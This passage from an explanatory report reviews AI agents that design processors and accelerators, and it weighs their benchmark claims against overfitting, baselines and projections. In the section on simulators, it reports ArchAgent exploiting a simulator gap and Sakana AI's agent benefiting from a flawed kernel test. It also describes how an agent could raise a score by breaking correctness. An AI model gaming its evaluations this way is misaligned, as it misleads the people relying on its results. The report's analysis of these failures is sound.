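The tournament started from a textbook five-stage RISC-V core with no caches or branch predictor. One agent proposed changes, and another wrote the RTL for each in a separate worktree. Each change then went through formal verification, a comparison with a reference model, layout for an FPGA and a CoreMark run. The harness merged a change only if it passed the correctness checks and raised the CoreMark score.

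In just under ten hours, the agents made 73 proposals, and the harness accepted 10. Three proposals were under way at a time, and each took about 25 minutes.

| | Baseline | Final core | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreMark rounds per second | 301 | 577 | +92% |
| Clock rate | 135 MHz | 199 MHz | +47% |
| CoreMark per MHz | 2.23 | 2.90 | +30% |
| FPGA lookup tables | | | −40% |

The overall gain of about 1.92× is the product of a 1.47× faster clock and 1.30× more work per tick, so the faster clock contributed more.

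The baseline left room for some easy gains. It divided numbers in a single tick, which takes a separate row of subtractors for every bit of the result. Few engineers would have built a divider this way. An agent replaced it with one that reuses a single row over many ticks, which cut the number of lookup tables by about half. Another accepted change made the processor predict that backward branches will jump, which is usually right because most of them close a loop.

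The final core does 13% more work per megahertz than VexRiscv and about as much as the five-stage version of the Tokyo core. But AI Beat gives only CoreMark scores, and the harness used CoreMark to choose the changes, so other programs may gain less.

The loop is easy to write, but the project's author stresses that "the verifier is not commodity". Without the correctness checks, an agent could raise the score by removing the wait after a memory load, and the core would compute with stale values.

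### Caches, prefetchers and branch predictors

Other systems search for one component of a large processor. ArchAgent, for example, worked on cache replacement. A cache holds a small part of a program's data close to the processor. When it is full, each new block has to replace an old one. The usual baseline, LRU, evicts the least recently used block.

LRU can fail badly. Suppose a cache holds three blocks and a loop reads A, B, C and D over and over. LRU evicts A to make room for D, just before the loop reads A again. It then evicts B to make room for A, and this repeats so that every read misses. A policy that always keeps A and B, and gives the third place to C and D in turn, finds the data in the cache on half of the reads.

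Better policies predict how soon a program will need each block again. ArchAgent started from the code of Mockingjay, one such policy published in 2022, and had Gemini models rewrite it. After an 18-day search, ArchAgent's policy completed 0.9% more instructions per clock cycle than Mockingjay on 19 programs from SPEC 2006, an old benchmark suite. Earlier advances were typically 1% to 3%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times as fast as the human designers of earlier policies, but it could build on their code.

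The lead was larger on recorded programs from Google's data centers. Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU there, and the best earlier policy was an older one, SHiP. In two days, ArchAgent removed Mockingjay's main mechanisms and arrived at something close to SHiP. But when a block leaves the cache, SHiP learns whether it was useful, while the new policy learns at every access and so adapts sooner. With four cores, the new policy was 8.2% faster than LRU, compared with 2.9% for SHiP.

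Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, moved on to prefetchers, circuits that predict which data a program will need and fetch it early. They followed the rules of a 2026 championship, which require a prefetcher at each of three cache levels. Changing all three at once made the search too large, so the system improved the first, froze it and went on to the next. After it had worked through all three, it adjusted them together.

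After up to two months, the result was 0.3% faster overall than BertiGO, the human-designed winner. On one core with limited memory bandwidth, it was 4.6% faster than the championship's baseline, while BertiGO was 2.6% faster. With several cores, it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO, because the researchers left the slow multi-core simulations until the last stage.

One run of this search evaluated over 12,000 candidates. About half contributed to no improvement, and the average candidate stayed close to the baseline even as the best one got better. The search therefore depended heavily on testing many candidates. It also depended on weaker designs, because some steps toward the best one lowered the score. The largest single gain, 4%, came from combining designs that had developed separately.

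A third system, from Carnegie Mellon University, tried only 100 candidates per run, with the newer Claude Opus 5. Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, applied it to all three kinds of component. The table compares each system's result with a leading human design, in instructions per tick:

| System | Component | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArchAgent | Cache replacement, SPEC 2006 | Mockingjay | 0.9% faster |
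| ArchAgent | Cache replacement, Google programs | SHiP | 5.3 points more gain over LRU |
| ArchAgent v2 | Prefetchers at three levels | BertiGO | 0.3% faster |
| Agentic Architect | First-level prefetcher | MLOP | 4.9% faster on one core, 6.7% on four |
| Agentic Architect | Second-level prefetcher | SPP+PPF | 2.6% faster on one core, 2.0% on four |
| Agentic Architect | Cache replacement | Mockingjay | 1.4% faster on one core, 1.7% on four |
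| Agentic Architect | Branch predictor | TAGE-SC-L | 2.4% slower, with 11% of the area |

The prefetcher results don't show that Agentic Architect is the better system, because Kypriotis and colleagues didn't test BertiGO.

The agent designed the branch predictor for performance per watt, which explains its odd design. By that measure, it beat TAGE-SC-L by 2.4%. The large saving in area is less impressive, since MPP, a small human-designed predictor, is slightly faster than the agent's and only a little larger.

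People helped shape these results. In one experiment, Kypriotis and colleagues started from plain LRU, and the model kept reinventing Mockingjay's way of ranking blocks. The researchers banned that method in the prompt, and the next search produced their best replacement policy, which ranks blocks by how many ticks the processor would lose without them.

None of the three systems invented much that was entirely new. Kypriotis and colleagues found mostly new combinations of known mechanisms, and a few new signals for the circuits to act on. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the novelty of their prefetchers as limited. Combining known parts is still useful, because the parts compete for storage and bandwidth, and an engineer could try only a few of the possible combinations by hand.

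### Gains that shrink on new programs

A search picks the design with the highest score, and part of that score is luck. Suppose 1,000 proposed changes have no real value, but quirks in the test programs make each change speed them up or slow them down by a random amount. If these effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1%, the best change will show a gain of about 3.2%, but its expected gain on new programs is zero.

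Researchers call this overfitting. Hidden test programs can expose it, as they did in the CHIA experiment. Kypriotis and colleagues used 58 recorded program runs to develop their replacement policies and 155 others to test them. These are the gains over LRU on one core:

| Policy | Programs used in the search | Unseen programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mockingjay | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Agent's policy, started from Mockingjay | 6.0% | 2.4% |
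| Agent's policy, started from LRU | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Anyone choosing by the first column would have picked the wrong policy. The unseen set includes Google's programs, which differ from the rest and which Mockingjay handles poorly, so luck isn't the whole explanation. The result on unseen programs still matters, because a chip's customers will also run programs that differ from the ones its designer used.

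ArchAgent's cache results lack this safeguard because Gupta and colleagues tested the final policies on longer stretches of the same programs. The 5.3-point lead therefore applies to those 11 Google workloads. The second version used the championship's separate test set.

Sometimes the goal is to fit a policy closely to one program. Gupta and colleagues also had ArchAgent tune 13 settings of its policy separately for each SPEC program, which raised the policy's lead over Mockingjay from 0.9% to about 2.4%. An operator who knows which program a chip will run could load that program's settings before running it.

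The finished design doesn't show how many candidates there were or which programs decided between them, and readers need to know both. SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, has published a warning on its blog that a final design can hide how the search arrived at it.

### Frostbite

Architect Labs gave its agents much more freedom, letting them design a new instruction set along with the compiler, the circuit and the layout. Its *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes the result as a general-purpose processor that AI discovered, designed and verified. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it plans to develop custom chips with customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

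People chose 25 small test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. The agents read research papers, modeled ideas in Python and settled on interaction nets, a way of running programs that dates from 1990. An interaction net represents a program as a web of nodes. Each node has one main connection, and when two nodes are joined at their main connections, a rule replaces the pair.

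Addition makes a good small example. Write 0 for zero and S for "one more than", so that S(S(0)) is 2. Two rules are enough:

```text
rule 1:  add(S(x), y)  ->  S(add(x, y))
rule 2:  add(0, y)     ->  y

2 + 1:   add(S(S(0)), S(0))
         S(add(S(0), S(0)))      by rule 1
         S(S(add(0, S(0))))      by rule 1
         S(S(S(0)))              by rule 2, which is 3
```

Each step changes only the `add` node and the node it meets. If the program contains another addition elsewhere, the hardware can work on both at once or in either order, and the answers are the same. (A practical processor would add ordinary binary numbers in one step.)

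The connections in the net already show which steps depend on each other, while an out-of-order processor has to detect these dependencies as the program runs. Each value is also used exactly once, so a program that needs a value twice has to copy it. Data can therefore stay in small memories next to the circuits that use it, without hardware to keep several caches consistent.

Architect Labs illustrates the benefit with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The net takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of steps that must run one after another is only 262, so on average about 12 steps can run at once. A program that is one long chain would gain little from running steps in parallel.

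The idea of building such hardware wasn't new. Tendrils Compute, the startup behind the programming language that Frostbite uses, is designing its own processor around interaction nets, according to its investor f4.fund. The agents chose the idea from the literature and turned it into a complete design.

Their first specification ran to 141 pages and covered the programming model, the software that manages a running program and the main blocks of the chip. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that many of the specification's numbers turned out to be physically impossible once the agents had written the first RTL, and that the team deleted the document. This was sensible, because agents that kept reading the old estimates might have gone on designing around them.

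Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the whole chip. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they considered 58 ideas and kept 37. One feature, which nobody had requested, lets an idle part of the chip take over work from a busy neighbor, or power down if there is none to take. Programmers have long used a similar method, called work stealing, to share jobs between ordinary processor cores.

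### How much better is Frostbite?

Frostbite's 4.59-fold advantage in performance per watt combines 3.83 on the fifteen unseen programs with 6.02 on the ten used for tuning, a figure that TechSpot gives. It is the geometric mean of the two, weighted by the number of programs:

```text
(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) = 4.59
```

The geometric mean is the usual way to average ratios. If a chip is twice as efficient on one program and half as efficient on another, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary average would be a misleading 1.25.

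The 3.83 figure is the better prediction for a new program, since the agents could not adapt the design to those fifteen programs. Overfitting probably explains only part of the gap between the two figures, because the ten tuning programs may also suit interaction nets better. Testing an early version of Frostbite on both sets would help separate the two causes.

Even 3.83 may be too high for ordinary use. The unseen programs come from the same five categories as the others, and the company added five of them later. The programs are also small. Three of them follow a standard benchmark suite but are 64 times smaller than the suite's versions, and a design that relies on small local memories may perform worse when the data no longer fits in them.

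The comparison core matters as much as the programs. Architect Labs calls it a modern superscalar core, which can start several instructions per tick, and TechSpot describes it as a simple in-order design of the kind phones use for background tasks. Both can be true. Simple cores often do more work per watt than large, fast ones, so this one isn't easy to beat on efficiency. But the result doesn't show that Frostbite could match the speed of a laptop processor, because a chip that runs at half the speed on an eighth of the power also has four times the performance per watt.

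Architect Labs won't name the core, for legal reasons, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims*, a chapter of Harvard's *Architecture 2.0*, lists the baseline among the facts readers need before they can trust such a result.

Frostbite also can't run existing x86 or Arm software. Its programs are written in Vine, the language from Tendrils Compute, so a customer would have to rewrite software or wait for new tools. The two processors therefore run different versions of each program, built with different compilers, and part of the measured difference may come from the code.

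Finally, Dosi (2026) notes in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* that the result comes from a simulation of a 7-nanometer design. Architect Labs reports a finished GDSII file, which puts Frostbite at the same level of evidence as VerCore. *What the Architect Owns*, another chapter of the Harvard textbook, warns against treating a quick estimate of average power as evidence about sustained heat or as sign-off. Architect Labs plans to let the public run programs on an FPGA version, but that won't measure the 7-nanometer design's efficiency.

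### When the simulator is wrong

A search can also overfit to the simulator. Every fast simulator leaves something out, and a search that tries thousands of designs is likely to find one that benefits from the omission. Suppose a simulator counts every table lookup as one tick, whatever the table's size. A predictor with a million entries will then seem better than one with a thousand. In a real chip, the larger table would take several ticks to read and might not fit at all.

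In early experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that ArchAgent had exploited a gap in its simulator, which made a policy appear to beat Mockingjay even though it wasn't a better design. Sakana AI's agent had similarly benefited from a flawed test of GPU kernels.

Stating the hardware's limits in the prompt helps but isn't enough, since ArchAgent's models sometimes produced designs that broke them. The later systems check some limits automatically. ArchAgent v2 adds up each prefetcher's storage and rejects any design over the championship's limit, which is 32 kilobytes for the first cache level. Agentic Architect estimates a design's area and power before simulating it, and its main experiments allowed each to exceed the starting design's by at most 30%.

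Both checks depend on what the agent declares. In ArchAgent v2, the model updates the code that reports how much storage its design needs, so an omission would make the design look smaller than it is. Gonzalez and colleagues had other models review whether the reports matched the designs, and checked the final design's report by hand.

A more thorough safeguard is to measure something closer to the hardware. Gupta and colleagues recommend simulating RTL or running it on FPGAs, which would also give the search real data on clock rate and area. The tournament could do this from the start because its core is tiny. For a large processor, someone first has to turn each idea into working RTL, so researchers use fast models instead. A compromise is to build only the finalists in RTL.

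People can also look for the source of a gain by switching on a design's features one at a time. When Gupta and colleagues did this for their SPEC policy, two mechanisms accounted for most of the improvement. One makes the cache less likely to evict frequently used blocks, and the other admits fewer new blocks when the cache is under pressure. Both make sense in a real cache. A gain that nobody can explain may come from a flaw in the simulator, so the simulator is the first thing to check. This work is slow, and Gupta and colleagues expect it to remain a bottleneck.

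## Accelerators designed together with their software

VerCore could run ordinary RISC-V programs as soon as its circuit worked, because compilers for that instruction set already existed. A new AI accelerator usually has no such software, so someone has to write programs for it, and the best circuit depends on what those programs do.

### What an AI accelerator computes

A language model consists mostly of tables of numbers called weights. To produce a token, the computer multiplies a list of numbers by one table after another:

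```text
| 1  2 |   | 5 |   | 1×5 + 2×6 |   | 17 |
| 3  4 | × | 6 | = | 3×5 + 4×6 | = | 39 |
```

Multiplying a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications. No row depends on another, so a circuit with enough multipliers can work on many rows at once. *Design and Optimization of Efficient Digital Machine Learning Accelerators* (Tang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements that underlie many accelerators. A SIMD unit applies one instruction to many numbers at once. A systolic array passes numbers from each multiplier to its neighbor, so the chip reads them from memory less often.

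The model also has to take earlier text into account, which it does through attention. Each layer computes a key `k` and a value `v` for every token, and a query `q` for the newest one. All three are lists of numbers, of length `d` in this simplified version:

```text
score_i  = (q · k_i) / sqrt(d)
weight_i = exp(score_i - m) / (sum of exp(score_j - m) over all j)
output   = sum of weight_i × v_i over all i
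```

The second line, called softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Subtracting the largest score, `m`, keeps the exponentials from growing too large.

Earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, stores 73,728 numbers per token, or 147 kilobytes at 16 bits each. After 32,768 tokens the cache holds 4.8 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token. Memory therefore often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

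### Where circuit and software meet

An accelerator needs several layers of software. The driver runs on the main computer and sends commands to the accelerator. Firmware runs on small control processors inside the accelerator, and kernels carry out particular operations such as matrix multiplication.

Redwood, the accelerator from Architect Labs, is a grid of identical tiles. A Chinese translation of the Redwood paper, in 半导体行业观察's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), explains how a tile runs a kernel:

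1. A control unit starts the tile's small RISC-V core, which already has the kernel in its instruction memory.
2. The core receives a function call and writes a list of tasks to particular addresses.
3. A hardware task manager hands the tasks to the matrix unit, the vector unit and the circuits that move data.
4. The core can sit idle until an interrupt signals that the tasks are done.

The circuit and the software have to agree on every detail of this exchange. Suppose, for illustration, that a kernel requests some data like this:

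```c
task[SOURCE] = weights;   // where the data starts
task[LENGTH] = 4096;      // bytes, or 16-bit numbers?
task[START]  = 1;
```

If the kernel gives a length in bytes and the circuit treats it as a count of 16-bit numbers, the circuit reads twice as much data as it should, though both could still pass their own tests.

Designers also have to decide which work to do in dedicated hardware and which to leave to software. A dedicated circuit for the exponentials in softmax is fast but takes up chip area. Redwood instead calculates them on its existing vector units, using a method from the GPU kernel FlashAttention-4. If one team had finished the hardware before another started on the kernels, the hardware team would have had to guess which option the kernels would need.

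An agent can also write all the software for an accelerator. *EdgeALM* (2026) describes an accelerator for audio language models. The agent writes the software from scratch, compares the software's outputs with a reference and then runs the whole model on an FPGA. Once that works, the agent looks for slow steps and rewrites them. Its measurements may also suggest changes to the RTL. People set the goals and monitor progress.

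### VerTQ

VerTQ, which Verkor presented in May 2026, handles only attention. It implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the KV cache. VerTQ sits between the main processor and memory, compresses the keys and values by a factor of 4.3, and computes attention without decompressing them. This would shrink the 4.8-gigabyte cache to about 1.1 gigabytes.

Verkor's user supplied the TurboQuant paper and software, chose the FPGA and set a target clock speed of 125 megahertz. The user also suggested placing the block in front of memory and wanted it to work with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Design Conductor then spent about 80 hours defining the interfaces, designing a 240-cycle pipeline, writing the RTL and tests, and laying out the design for the FPGA. The FPGA consists of four dies, and signals cross between them slowly, so the agent arranged the circuit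 to minimize crossings.

Krishna and colleagues report 5,129 floating-point units and a clock rate of 125 megahertz, but these figures probably describe different versions of the design. The 5,129 units belong to a version with eight attention decoders, which needs about 1.9 million lookup tables, more than the roughly 1.7 million on the FPGA. A version with one decoder needs 500,619 lookup tables and fits.

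The agent built its own floating-point circuits, including a unit for the exponentials in softmax. The unit approximated them with a polynomial, and the agent discovered that the error was too large for some negative inputs. It switched to a fifth-degree polynomial:

```text
exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120
       = 1 + x(1 + x(1/2 + x(1/6 + x(1/24 + x/120))))
```

The second form, Horner's method, needs fewer multiplications. The extra terms make the result more accurate. At x = −0.693, where the exact answer is very close to 0.5, stopping at x³ gives 0.4916, which is 1.7% too low. Using all the terms gives 0.4999, an error of about 0.03%, which is smaller than the rounding error that 16-bit floating-point numbers can introduce. The approximation gets worse for more negative inputs, so designers commonly split off a power of two first and use the polynomial only for the remainder.

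Krishna and colleagues also credit the agent with a possibly new way of factoring the polynomial to reduce delay. The new part can't be Horner's method, which is two centuries old and requires each multiplication to finish before the next can start. The correction is more convincing evidence of skill, because the agent had to distinguish a real error from many harmless rounding differences.

### What VerTQ's tests leave open

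VerTQ has not run on a physical FPGA. The 125 megahertz figure comes from the layout tools, which processed the block "out of context", meaning without the circuits that would surround it in a full system. The computer running vLLM was also part of the simulation. The user had asked for all of this and planned to add the connection to a real FPGA later.

The largest test ran all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, but with a context of only 64 tokens, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Krishna and colleagues attribute this limit to a shortage of simulation servers and say more hardware would allow contexts such as 32,000 tokens. A short test can find a layer that is wired up incorrectly, but it is much less likely to find rounding errors that build up as softmax adds thousands of terms, or a memory address that overflows once the cache is large. A compressed cache is also most useful for long contexts.

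The circuit has no error handling because the user told the agent to leave it out. That is reasonable for a prototype with a simulated host, but a product would need to handle invalid requests. Krishna and colleagues don't report speed in tokens per second, so it is not yet clear how much VerTQ would help.

### Is that task 80 times larger?

According to Krishna and colleagues, the second version of Design Conductor can handle tasks 80 times larger than the first could. They don't define the size of a task. They do report what each design used, relative to VerCore:

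| Design | Token cost | Running time | Approximate hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerCore (first version) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Floating-point adder | 2.1 | 0.75 | 9 |
| New feature for a network switch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 |
| AES encryption core | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| VerTQ | 12 | 6.7 | 80 |

The token figures are in dollars because a token the model writes costs more than one it has already processed. The figures depend on both how much model work Verkor paid for and the models' prices, which changed between the versions. Running time includes waiting for simulators and layout tools, and it falls when subagents work in parallel.

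Neither figure measures the size of a design, since the tiny adder cost twice as much as VerCore. A large design can also cost little for its size if it repeats the same parts. VerTQ, for example, has eight copies of its decoder, but an agent only has to design the decoder once.

A task could therefore be 80 times larger by some measure and still need only 12 times the tokens. But 12 times 6.7 is also about 80. If Verkor multiplied the increase in tokens by the increase in running time, the result means little, because a longer run naturally uses more tokens. The 12-fold increase in tokens and the 80-hour run are better evidence that the system can keep working on a larger project.

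### Redwood

Redwood, an accelerator announced in August 2026, runs whole language models, while VerTQ runs only their attention step. Architect Labs intends Redwood for robots, drones and other devices with limited power.

Two human architects wrote a specification of the workload and the main constraints. *Redwood* reports that the company's AI system then produced the performance model, RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels in under two weeks, with no human work below the level of the specification. By then, the small version, Redwood Nano, was running on an AMD FPGA. The first language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ran in the third week, according to the translation in 半导体行业观察.

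The architects could still steer the design by changing the specification. The system rebuilt, rechecked and redeployed the hardware within 48 hours of each change, though Architect Labs says this excludes full-chip runs, which depend on the speed of the EDA tools. The AI system's share of the Redwood design therefore depends on how detailed the specification was and how often the architects revised it.

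Architect Labs also reports that the tests for every block covered more than 95% of the code and more than 95% of the listed situations. The AI system also wrote those tests, so running the design on an FPGA provides better evidence that it works. Redwood Nano runs on the FPGA at 250 megahertz and produces text with real models, which tests the circuit, firmware and kernels together. The company says the first RTL it moved to the FPGA had no bugs, which can only mean that nobody has found one yet.

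In another experiment, a Qwen model running on Redwood suggested improvements to Redwood's timing and kernels. Architect Labs calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. But the model would have made equally good suggestions on any computer, so the experiment mostly shows that Redwood can run the model.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Architect Labs' best-known figures are projections. They compare a Redwood chip that doesn't exist with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, gives the numbers behind them, for Qwen3-0.6B:

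| | Redwood Nano on an FPGA | Jetson Orin Nano | Redwood at 8 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | Measured | Measured | Projected |
| Clock rate | 250 MHz | 1,020 MHz | |
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 28 | 49 |
| Power | | 2.59 W | 1.335 W |

The measured Redwood is less than half as fast as the Jetson. The projected version is 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson and uses 1.9 times less power, giving it 3.4 times the performance per watt.

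Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company used the FPGA measurements to calibrate an estimate for Samsung's 8-nanometer process, which is in the same class as the Jetson's. The speed estimate matches a simple calculation:

```text
12.1 tokens per second × (1020 MHz / 250 MHz) = 49.4 tokens per second
```

Architect Labs thus seems to have assumed that Redwood would run at the Jetson's clock rate and that its speed would rise in proportion to the clock rate. An FPGA run can't confirm the first, and the second holds only if memory can supply data fast enough. With 16-bit weights, the model is about 1.2 gigabytes, so generating 49 tokens per second would mean reading nearly 60 gigabytes per second, four times as much as on the FPGA. Smaller weights would reduce the amount of data read.

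The Jetson's score may also be low. At this clock rate its memory can deliver about 102 gigabytes per second, enough to read the model's 16-bit weights about 85 times a second, but it produced only 28 tokens per second. Better kernels might therefore make it considerably faster. Since Nvidia's power settings for the module range from 7 to 25 watts, the 2.59-watt figure probably covers only part of the module. The comparison is fair only if Redwood's 1.335-watt figure covers the same parts.

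Matthew Guthaus, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, makes the same basic objection in 芯智讯's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article. He points out that the performance figures are extrapolated from an FPGA, and that AI can make silly mistakes and so needs close supervision.

Redwood chips will also face newer competition by the time they go on sale. Buntz reports that Nvidia plans to release the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current Super version. If the measured 28 tokens per second also doubled, the new Jetson would produce 56, more than is projected for Redwood.

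### The same job for five models

Verkor and Architect Labs chose their own projects and reported their own successes. *HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu et al., 2026) gave five models the same ten programs and the same simple harness, and measured the results on an FPGA. Eight of the programs run small neural networks, and the other two process images.

Each program in HSCO-Bench starts out running on a single RISC-V core. The agent has to find the slow part, design an accelerator for it, write the driver, change the program to use the accelerator and connect everything in one system. People used to do this last step. In *GPT4AIGChip* (2023), they still had to correct the interfaces between generated modules and assemble the accelerator. HSCO-Bench makes the job easier by providing a template, standard connections and high-level synthesis, so the agent doesn't have to write RTL.

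Choosing the right part to speed up matters a great deal. If the accelerator makes a share `f` of the original running time `k` times faster, the whole program speeds up by

```text
speedup = 1 / ((1 - f) + f/k)
```

If an accelerator takes over work that accounts for half of a program's running time, it can at most double the program's speed, even if the accelerator is infinitely fast. Moving data to and from the accelerator takes time, which reduces the gain further.

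| Model | Working systems | Average speedup | At least twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 10 | 2.32× | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 10 | 1.92× | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 1.00× | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 of 10 | 1.00× | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 10 | 1.00× | 0 |

The average is a geometric mean in which each failure counts as 1. The number of working systems is a generous measure because a system could pass without getting any faster. Gemini and MiniMax had one success each, and neither success added any hardware. One of GPT-5.4's successes also added none.

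GPT-5.4 achieved the largest speedup, 16.22 times on the text part of an image-recognition model. Opus 4.6 sped up the same program 7.44 times with about a third as much added hardware. GPT-5.4 tended to build one large accelerator, while Opus 4.6 built small ones and had the software feed them a piece at a time. The small accelerators succeeded more often, but their software spent more time moving data.

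Many failures occurred where hardware and software meet. Gemini often failed to update the number that identifies an accelerator to the rest of the system. GPT-5.4 had trouble with the circuits that fetch data from memory, and its code sometimes called library functions that don't exist on a computer without an operating system. Opus 4.6's few failures came late, when a finished system hung or gave wrong numbers.

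The successful agents also left most of the FPGA unused. The basic system occupies 13% of it, and the largest design added another 23.67%, averaged over three kinds of resource. Nearly all the working designs had a single accelerator, usually for matrix multiplication. Kimi K2.5 tried to build three separate units for one language model, but the result didn't compile.

These scores don't contradict Architect Labs, whose system is built for chip design and had weeks to work. The five models are also older than today's best. But Redwood coordinates many tiles with several units in each, which is far beyond anything the agents completed in HSCO-Bench, and no outside group has yet repeated a project of that size.

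## From a layout to a manufactured chip

A research project's GDSII file is usually far from a chip that a company could sell. Even a small layout contains many cells besides those of the circuit. Hickey counts 43,884 cells in the processor design submitted for manufacture, of which only 11,212 belong to the logic and its clock. The others fill gaps, steady the supply voltage or protect the transistors during manufacture. About a quarter of the 11,212 only repair timing or distribute the clock. The layout software added all of these cells automatically.

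### What a research layout leaves out

A commercial chip needs several more kinds of work, and agents have shown much less of it than of writing RTL.

| Step | What it adds | What agents have done so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real PDK | The factory's actual rules, and data on slow and fast transistors | Laid out small circuits for real 130 and 28 nm processes, not always cleanly |
| Memories and analog blocks | Caches, clock generators, fast links to other chips | VerCore leaves its caches outside the core |
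| Power and heat | Enough metal to carry the current, and a way to remove the heat | Frostbite has estimates from simulation |
| Test circuits | A way to find defective chips | VerCore's requirements don't ask for any |
| Packaging | Connections from the silicon to a circuit board | The shuttle service handles this for Hickey's chip |
| Sign-off | Final checks on timing, spacing and wiring | OpenLayout's three largest layouts still broke spacing or width rules |
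| Testing returned chips | Proof that the silicon works | OpenAI's models helped engineers start up Jalapeño |

Analog blocks are particularly hard for coding agents. A phase-locked loop, for example, generates a chip's fast clock from a slower one, and its behavior depends on continuously varying voltages. RTL can't describe that behavior, so an agent can't write Verilog and have a synthesis tool generate the circuit. Chip companies often buy such blocks ready-made.

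Power delivery gets harder as chips grow. A chip that draws 500 watts at 0.75 volts needs a current of 667 amperes. If the voltage may fall by at most 5% on its way to the transistors, the whole supply path must have a resistance below about 56 millionths of an ohm. Where the voltage falls further, gates switch more slowly, and a path that met its target in the timing report can fail in the chip. VerCore is so small that this hardly matters, so its layout is little evidence of whether an agent could handle power delivery in a larger chip.

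Test circuits help detect manufacturing defects, which verification can't find because they aren't in the design. Suppose a speck of dust breaks the wire to the ninth register of the 8-bit adder, so the register always stores 0. The chip then computes 200 + 100 = 44, although the RTL and the layout are both correct. To catch such defects, engineers add a mode that links the registers into a long chain. For every chip made, a test machine shifts a pattern of bits into the chain, runs the chip for one tick, and shifts the result out.

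### What a mistake costs

A factory makes a set of masks for each design, and for an advanced process a set can cost around $30 million. If an error forces the company to buy a second set, the expected extra cost is

```text
risk of a repeat × cost of the masks = 0.01 × $30,000,000 = $300,000
```

for each percentage point of risk. An agent that saves $1 million in engineering time but raises the risk by four points therefore loses money, because the added risk costs $1.2 million. The same sum also favors using agents for checking. If $100,000 worth of extra simulation and model use lowers the risk by one point, it pays for itself three times over.

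Delay can cost more than the masks. If a chip would earn $10 million a month and remaking it takes four months, each percentage point of risk that it must be remade adds another $400,000 to the expected cost. But many repairs don't need a full set of masks. Engineers scatter spare gates across a chip so that they can fix some bugs by changing only the wiring layers.

The risk is already high. In the 2026 Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, even though verification took about half of project time. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), Huxiu's analysis of the chip design market, cites a higher estimate from ChipAgents, a startup that sells design agents, that verification takes about 60% of engineering effort and writing RTL another 25%. ChipAgents has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but verification is the largest single task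 in both sources.

Cheap agents don't change the cost of manufacturing much. Hsu's four processor runs cost $9.80 in total, far less than a mask set. For a commercial chip, it matters more whether the agent's work raises or lowers the chance of a repeat manufacturing run, and nobody has published enough manufactured examples to tell.

### Chips made or submitted so far

Small projects avoid the full price of a set of masks by using a shuttle, a service that puts many designs on one set and splits the cost among the projects. Shuttles have let a few research groups send designs with AI-written RTL to a factory.

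| Design | Part done by AI | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023 | Derived the circuit from examples | Manufactured; ran Linux at 300 MHz |
| Chip-Chat, 2023 | GPT-4 wrote the Verilog in conversation with an engineer | Taped out |
| ChatCPU, 2024 | A fine-tuned language model helped write a six-stage RISC-V processor | Taped out at 130 nm |
| Hickey's design, 2026 | Claude agents wrote the RTL and the proofs | Submitted; chips due in May 2027 |
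| Jalapeño, 2026 | OpenAI's models optimized some of the circuits | Manufactured; samples run AI models |

The academy's chip is the clearest example of a machine-designed processor that works once manufactured, but no language model or coding agent helped design it. ChatCPU is closer to today's agents. Its language model described the processor in a specialized language, which left less room for error than plain Verilog. A tape-out shows that the layout passed the shuttle's checks, but the chip could still fail.

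Hickey's design was produced the most autonomously of the five, but it is also the least tested. The community shuttle Tiny Tapeout closed to new designs on September 7, 2026, and expects to deliver the chips on May 12, 2027. Until then, the design has the same level of evidence behind it as VerCore, although unlike VerCore it targets a manufacturing process that exists. The finished chip will also test the proofs' assumption that real gates behave like their mathematical models.

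None of the 2026 processors that agents largely designed, including VerCore, Frostbite and the Tokyo core, has been manufactured yet. Redwood's best-known figures also come from a projection.

The startup Quilter has gone further with circuit boards. In December 2025, it presented a small Linux computer with 843 parts on two boards, which booted the first time it was switched on. Quilter said that people spent 38.5 hours on the layout, compared with an estimated 428 hours by hand. Its system places parts and draws wires by trial and error, learning from physical rules that score each attempt, and isn't a language model. Engineers had already decided which parts to use and how to connect them, and the processor was an ordinary one from a catalog. The computer is good evidence that AI can automate physical layout, but a faulty board costs far less to replace than a chip, and the result gives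 no evidence about whether agents can design the circuits.

### What AI did for Jalapeño

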